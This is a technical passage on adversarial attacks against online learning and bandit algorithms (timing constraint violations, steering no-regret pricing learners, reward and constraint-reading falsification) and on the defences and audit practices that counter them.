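An opponent who can't break a bound on total violation can still influence when the violations happen. One example is the routing service with the exponential price, planned for 10,000 rounds with a fixed and genuine cap of one half. Left alone, it exceeds the cap from the third round until about round 4,500, and its hard violation reaches about 2,200.

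Suppose the carrier that runs the fast route knows the rule. For the first 5,000 rounds it charges so much that fast work saves nothing. The loss is then flat, so the share stays at 0, no violation accumulates and the algorithm's internal state does not change. An auditor who checks these rounds finds no violations. In round 5,001 the carrier restores the usual saving, and the service behaves as it would otherwise have done at the start, running above the cap for about 4,500 consecutive rounds, nearly all of them with no work checked. If a round lasts a minute, that is about three days, and the carrier chooses when they occur. Hard violation is again about 2,200, well within the theorem's maximum of about 4,200.

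A bound that holds after every round limits how much violation an opponent can cause early, but the opponent can use any unused allowance later. With Sarkar and Sinha's algorithm, waiting may even help the opponent, because the constant that controls the penalty on violations shrinks over time. If the penalty has not yet started to rise, it will respond more slowly later in the run.

The projection algorithm leaves less room for this. It learns the cap in the first round, so the carrier could not make it exceed the cap by changing the loss. An opponent would have to change the limit itself. With two coordinates, the proof of the T^(1/3) bound also works from any starting round, because the permitted set at that point still has a diameter of at most D. The violation in any n consecutive rounds is therefore at most 4GD·n^(1/3). With G = D = 1, that is 40 for any 1,000 rounds, whereas the service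 with the exponential price can reach 500. Balasundaram and colleagues showed with an onion-shaped construction that an opponent who knows the step sizes can still force a good deal of violation over a whole run. An auditor who cares about timing should ask for a bound on the violation in every stretch of a stated length, as well as a bound on the total.

### Low regret does not prevent steering

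Regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. A learner can therefore have very low regret even while an opponent steers it toward the actions the opponent wants.

An opponent can easily steer many standard learners because they choose actions based on each action's total payoff so far. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* calls a seller "mean-based" if it almost never posts a price whose total profit so far is clearly lower than another price's. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) represents such a learner's state as a list of these totals, one per action, which the opponent can shift by changing its own play.

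Suppose a rival's behaviour makes the higher of two prices earn 0.1 more per round for 1,000 rounds, giving it a lead of 100. The rival then changes its behaviour so that the lower price would earn 0.05 more per round. A learner that chooses the price with the larger total so far will stay with the higher price for another 2,000 rounds. Its regret at the end is about zero, because either price would have earned the same if held throughout.

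Hartline and colleagues prove that exploiting a known learning rule can raise prices for a whole market. In their example, the buyers' behaviour never changes and neither seller has private information about it. One seller uses a mean-based rule, and the other knows this and exploits it. Both charge more than the competitive price for a constant fraction of the run, and both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which no seller gains by departing from its assigned price. Yet the ordinary regret of both sellers, averaged over the rounds, goes to zero, so a regret test would pass both. The same test, applied to both players, would have detected the manipulation in the 2019 construction, because the manipulating player there had lasting regret.

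Calibrated regret, which is measured separately for each posted price, closes this gap if the regulator tests both sellers. When both have vanishing calibrated regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and the extra profit disappears. Testing one seller is not enough, because Hartline and colleagues discuss an independent result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which a seller with vanishing calibrated regret still ends up charging high prices. The other seller steered it there and would fail the audit. An operator that tests only its own software therefore can't rule out that a competitor is steering it.

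### When someone alters the rewards

An opponent who can falsify feedback, for example with fake clicks or reviews, has more power than one who can change only its own behaviour. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker who alters rewards can make any no-regret bandit learner choose a target option in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with a total alteration that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For a learner with regret of order √T, the total alteration is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

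An opponent who can falsify the rewards needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, so hiding the code does not help. Slower regret growth makes the learner easier to direct, because the learner follows the false rewards more closely. The regret theorem remains true, but it bounds regret measured on the false rewards.

Later defences bound regret on the true rewards. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let an opponent alter each reading after seeing the action, up to a known total C. Such an opponent does the most damage when the learner picks a rare action. Like the price audit, standard bandit algorithms divide each reading by the action's probability, so for an action with a 1% probability, an alteration of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 10. Di and Gu's algorithm assigns each action a separate limit on how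 far one reading can shift its estimate. For K actions described by d features, regret is then of order

√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can avoid the dC term. With 5 features, 100 actions and a million rounds, the first term is about 4,800, ignoring constants. If C is 1,000, the second adds 5,000. If C is 32,000, it adds 160,000, which is a poor guarantee but still not a useless one. The operator has to supply C, which past records cannot establish any more than they can a bound on drift.

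Learners that receive slopes instead of rewards are less fragile, as long as the action set is bounded. Altering a slope then adds at most the size of the alteration times the set's diameter to the true regret. If the set is unbounded, tiny alterations can cause extremely high regret in existing algorithms, according to *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025). With the paper's own algorithm, the added regret is again at most proportional to the total alteration, if the operator knows the steepest possible slope.

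A bound on robust regret still does not rule out steering between options of similar value. Ma and Zhou give an example with two options whose losses are 1 − 1/√T and 1 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always picks the worse option has a regret of 100, which an ordinary √T guarantee permits. A seller whose product is almost as good as the best one could therefore capture all the recommendations without violating such a guarantee.

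Detection is another defence. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) assumes that each option's true rewards come from one fixed distribution. After every round, the learner puts an error bar around each option's average reward. As in Xu's monitoring of loan models, it raises an alarm when no single value lies within all of an option's error bars so far. This test catches most earlier forms of manipulation against two popular algorithms, even though the opponent knows its false-alarm rate. Careful manipulation can still escape detection under some conditions, which depend partly on the first reward the learner receives. Against some learners that rely heavily on chance, it almost always escapes. The test also can't distinguish tampering from a real change in customers' tastes, so it doesn't suit a learner whose conditions shift.

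How much an opponent can achieve also depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives a criterion for telling which reinforcement-learning problems are vulnerable to such manipulation and which resist it no matter what algorithm the learner uses.

### False readings of the limit

A learner that stays safe in every round relies on its readings of the limit, and its margin covers only chance errors in them. In the earlier example, the service estimated the harm per unit of fast work from readings at a share of 0.5, and after 100 readings its margin was 4.5 standard errors, or 0.09. Lowering those readings by a total of 4.5, an average of 0.045 each, typically uses up the whole margin. The margin shrinks as readings accumulate, so a smaller persistent falsification can mislead the learner. After 10,000 readings, an average of 0.005 is enough.

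The remedy is to widen the margin by the largest shift that falsification could have caused in the estimate. In this example, if the total alteration is at most C, that shift is 2C/n after n readings. The table shows the largest permitted share for C = 20, assuming the estimate equals the true value of 0.6.

| Readings | Ordinary margin | Margin widened for falsification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
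| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The widened margin delays the service but has little effect in the long run. An opponent can still use it to hold the service back somewhat. Raising the first 1,000 readings by a total of 20 reduces the permitted share from 0.75 to 0.70, which costs money but causes no harm. Some safeguards are easier to exploit this way. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan's algorithm returns permanently to its safe action if no candidate cost function fits the record, so someone who can insert a few wild readings might stop it from learning altogether.

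Long-run guarantees have the same weakness. Aggarwal's bound on window violation holds only if the errors average zero. If someone makes every reading 0.01 too low, the service's true overspending over a million rounds can exceed the recorded amount by 10,000.

The closest results on constrained bandits concern limits that actually change between rounds. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) defines corruption C as the total distance between each round's average limit and the best-fitting fixed limit. Ordinary error bars fail here because they assume that every reading measures the same true value. If the learner sees the limit for every action, hard violation is of order √T + C, even though the learner does not know C. The same order holds for violation of the true limit if that limit is fixed and an opponent falsifies what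 the learner sees, committing to each falsification before the learner acts. This is because the true and falsified limits differ by at most C in total, though the falsified limits must also meet the theorem's other assumptions.

Under bandit feedback, the violation bound has the same order, but the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T. For a million rounds and C = 1,000, that is about a million, or one per round, so the bound guarantees nothing. Stradi and colleagues also limit only the expected cost of a randomized strategy. Their learner tries strategies that might be safe, whereas a per-round-safe learner uses only those already shown to be safe.

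When a budget is strict, a stopping rule can back up the learner's estimates. The algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) is given a bound on corruption and does nothing in any round where the recorded use of a resource is within one unit of its operating budget. The operator may set that budget below the real one, which could leave a reserve for under-reported use.

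Physical systems can compare several sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes tests in which a drone stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack. Comparing sensors avoids having to guess C, but someone must ensure that an attacker cannot reach both units.

### Publishing the bound or publishing the rule

An operator could publish the guarantee and keep the parameters private. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) provides some support for this. It considers an opponent that wants the best average payoff it could get by committing to one fixed strategy while the learner responds in its own interest. If the opponent knows only that the learner's regret is low, and not what the learner's payoffs are, no strategy guarantees this payoff against every such learner. The opponent may fall short by a constant amount per round,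 even if it has narrowed the learner's payoffs to two possibilities. But for an important family of algorithms, an opponent that also knows the step sizes and the form of the update can work out the payoffs from the learner's reactions and then steer the learner.

But this protection disappears if the opponent already knows the payoffs, as a competitor with similar costs might. It also doesn't protect against falsified rewards, because a published regret bound reveals the rate that Ma and Zhou's result requires. A stronger published guarantee can reveal more. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that an opponent can learn to steer a learner known to have low regret on every interval, even without knowing its payoffs. An opponent may also be able to infer step sizes from the system's behaviour, so an auditor can't tell how long they will stay secret.

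Secrecy also makes the guarantee harder to check. If the violation bound holds against an adaptive adversary, the operator can publish the learning rule without weakening the bound. The remaining reason for secrecy is to make steering and timing harder for opponents. That may justify keeping payoffs and parameters from competitors, but not from the auditor, who needs them to compute the bound. If a guarantee holds only while opponents don't know something, the certificate should list that as an assumption.

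Many bandit guarantees, however, depend on keeping the learner's future random choices private. Suppose a learner picks one of two options at random each round, and an opponent who can predict the pick assigns it a loss of 1 and the other option a loss of 0. After 10,000 rounds the learner has lost 10,000, while always picking the better option would have lost at most 5,000, so regret is at least 5,000. If the opponent cannot predict the picks, standard algorithms keep expected regret at order √T over T rounds. The operator can publish a cryptographic commitment to the random seed before the run and reveal the seed afterwards. The auditor can then check every draw, and no opponent can learn a draw in advance.
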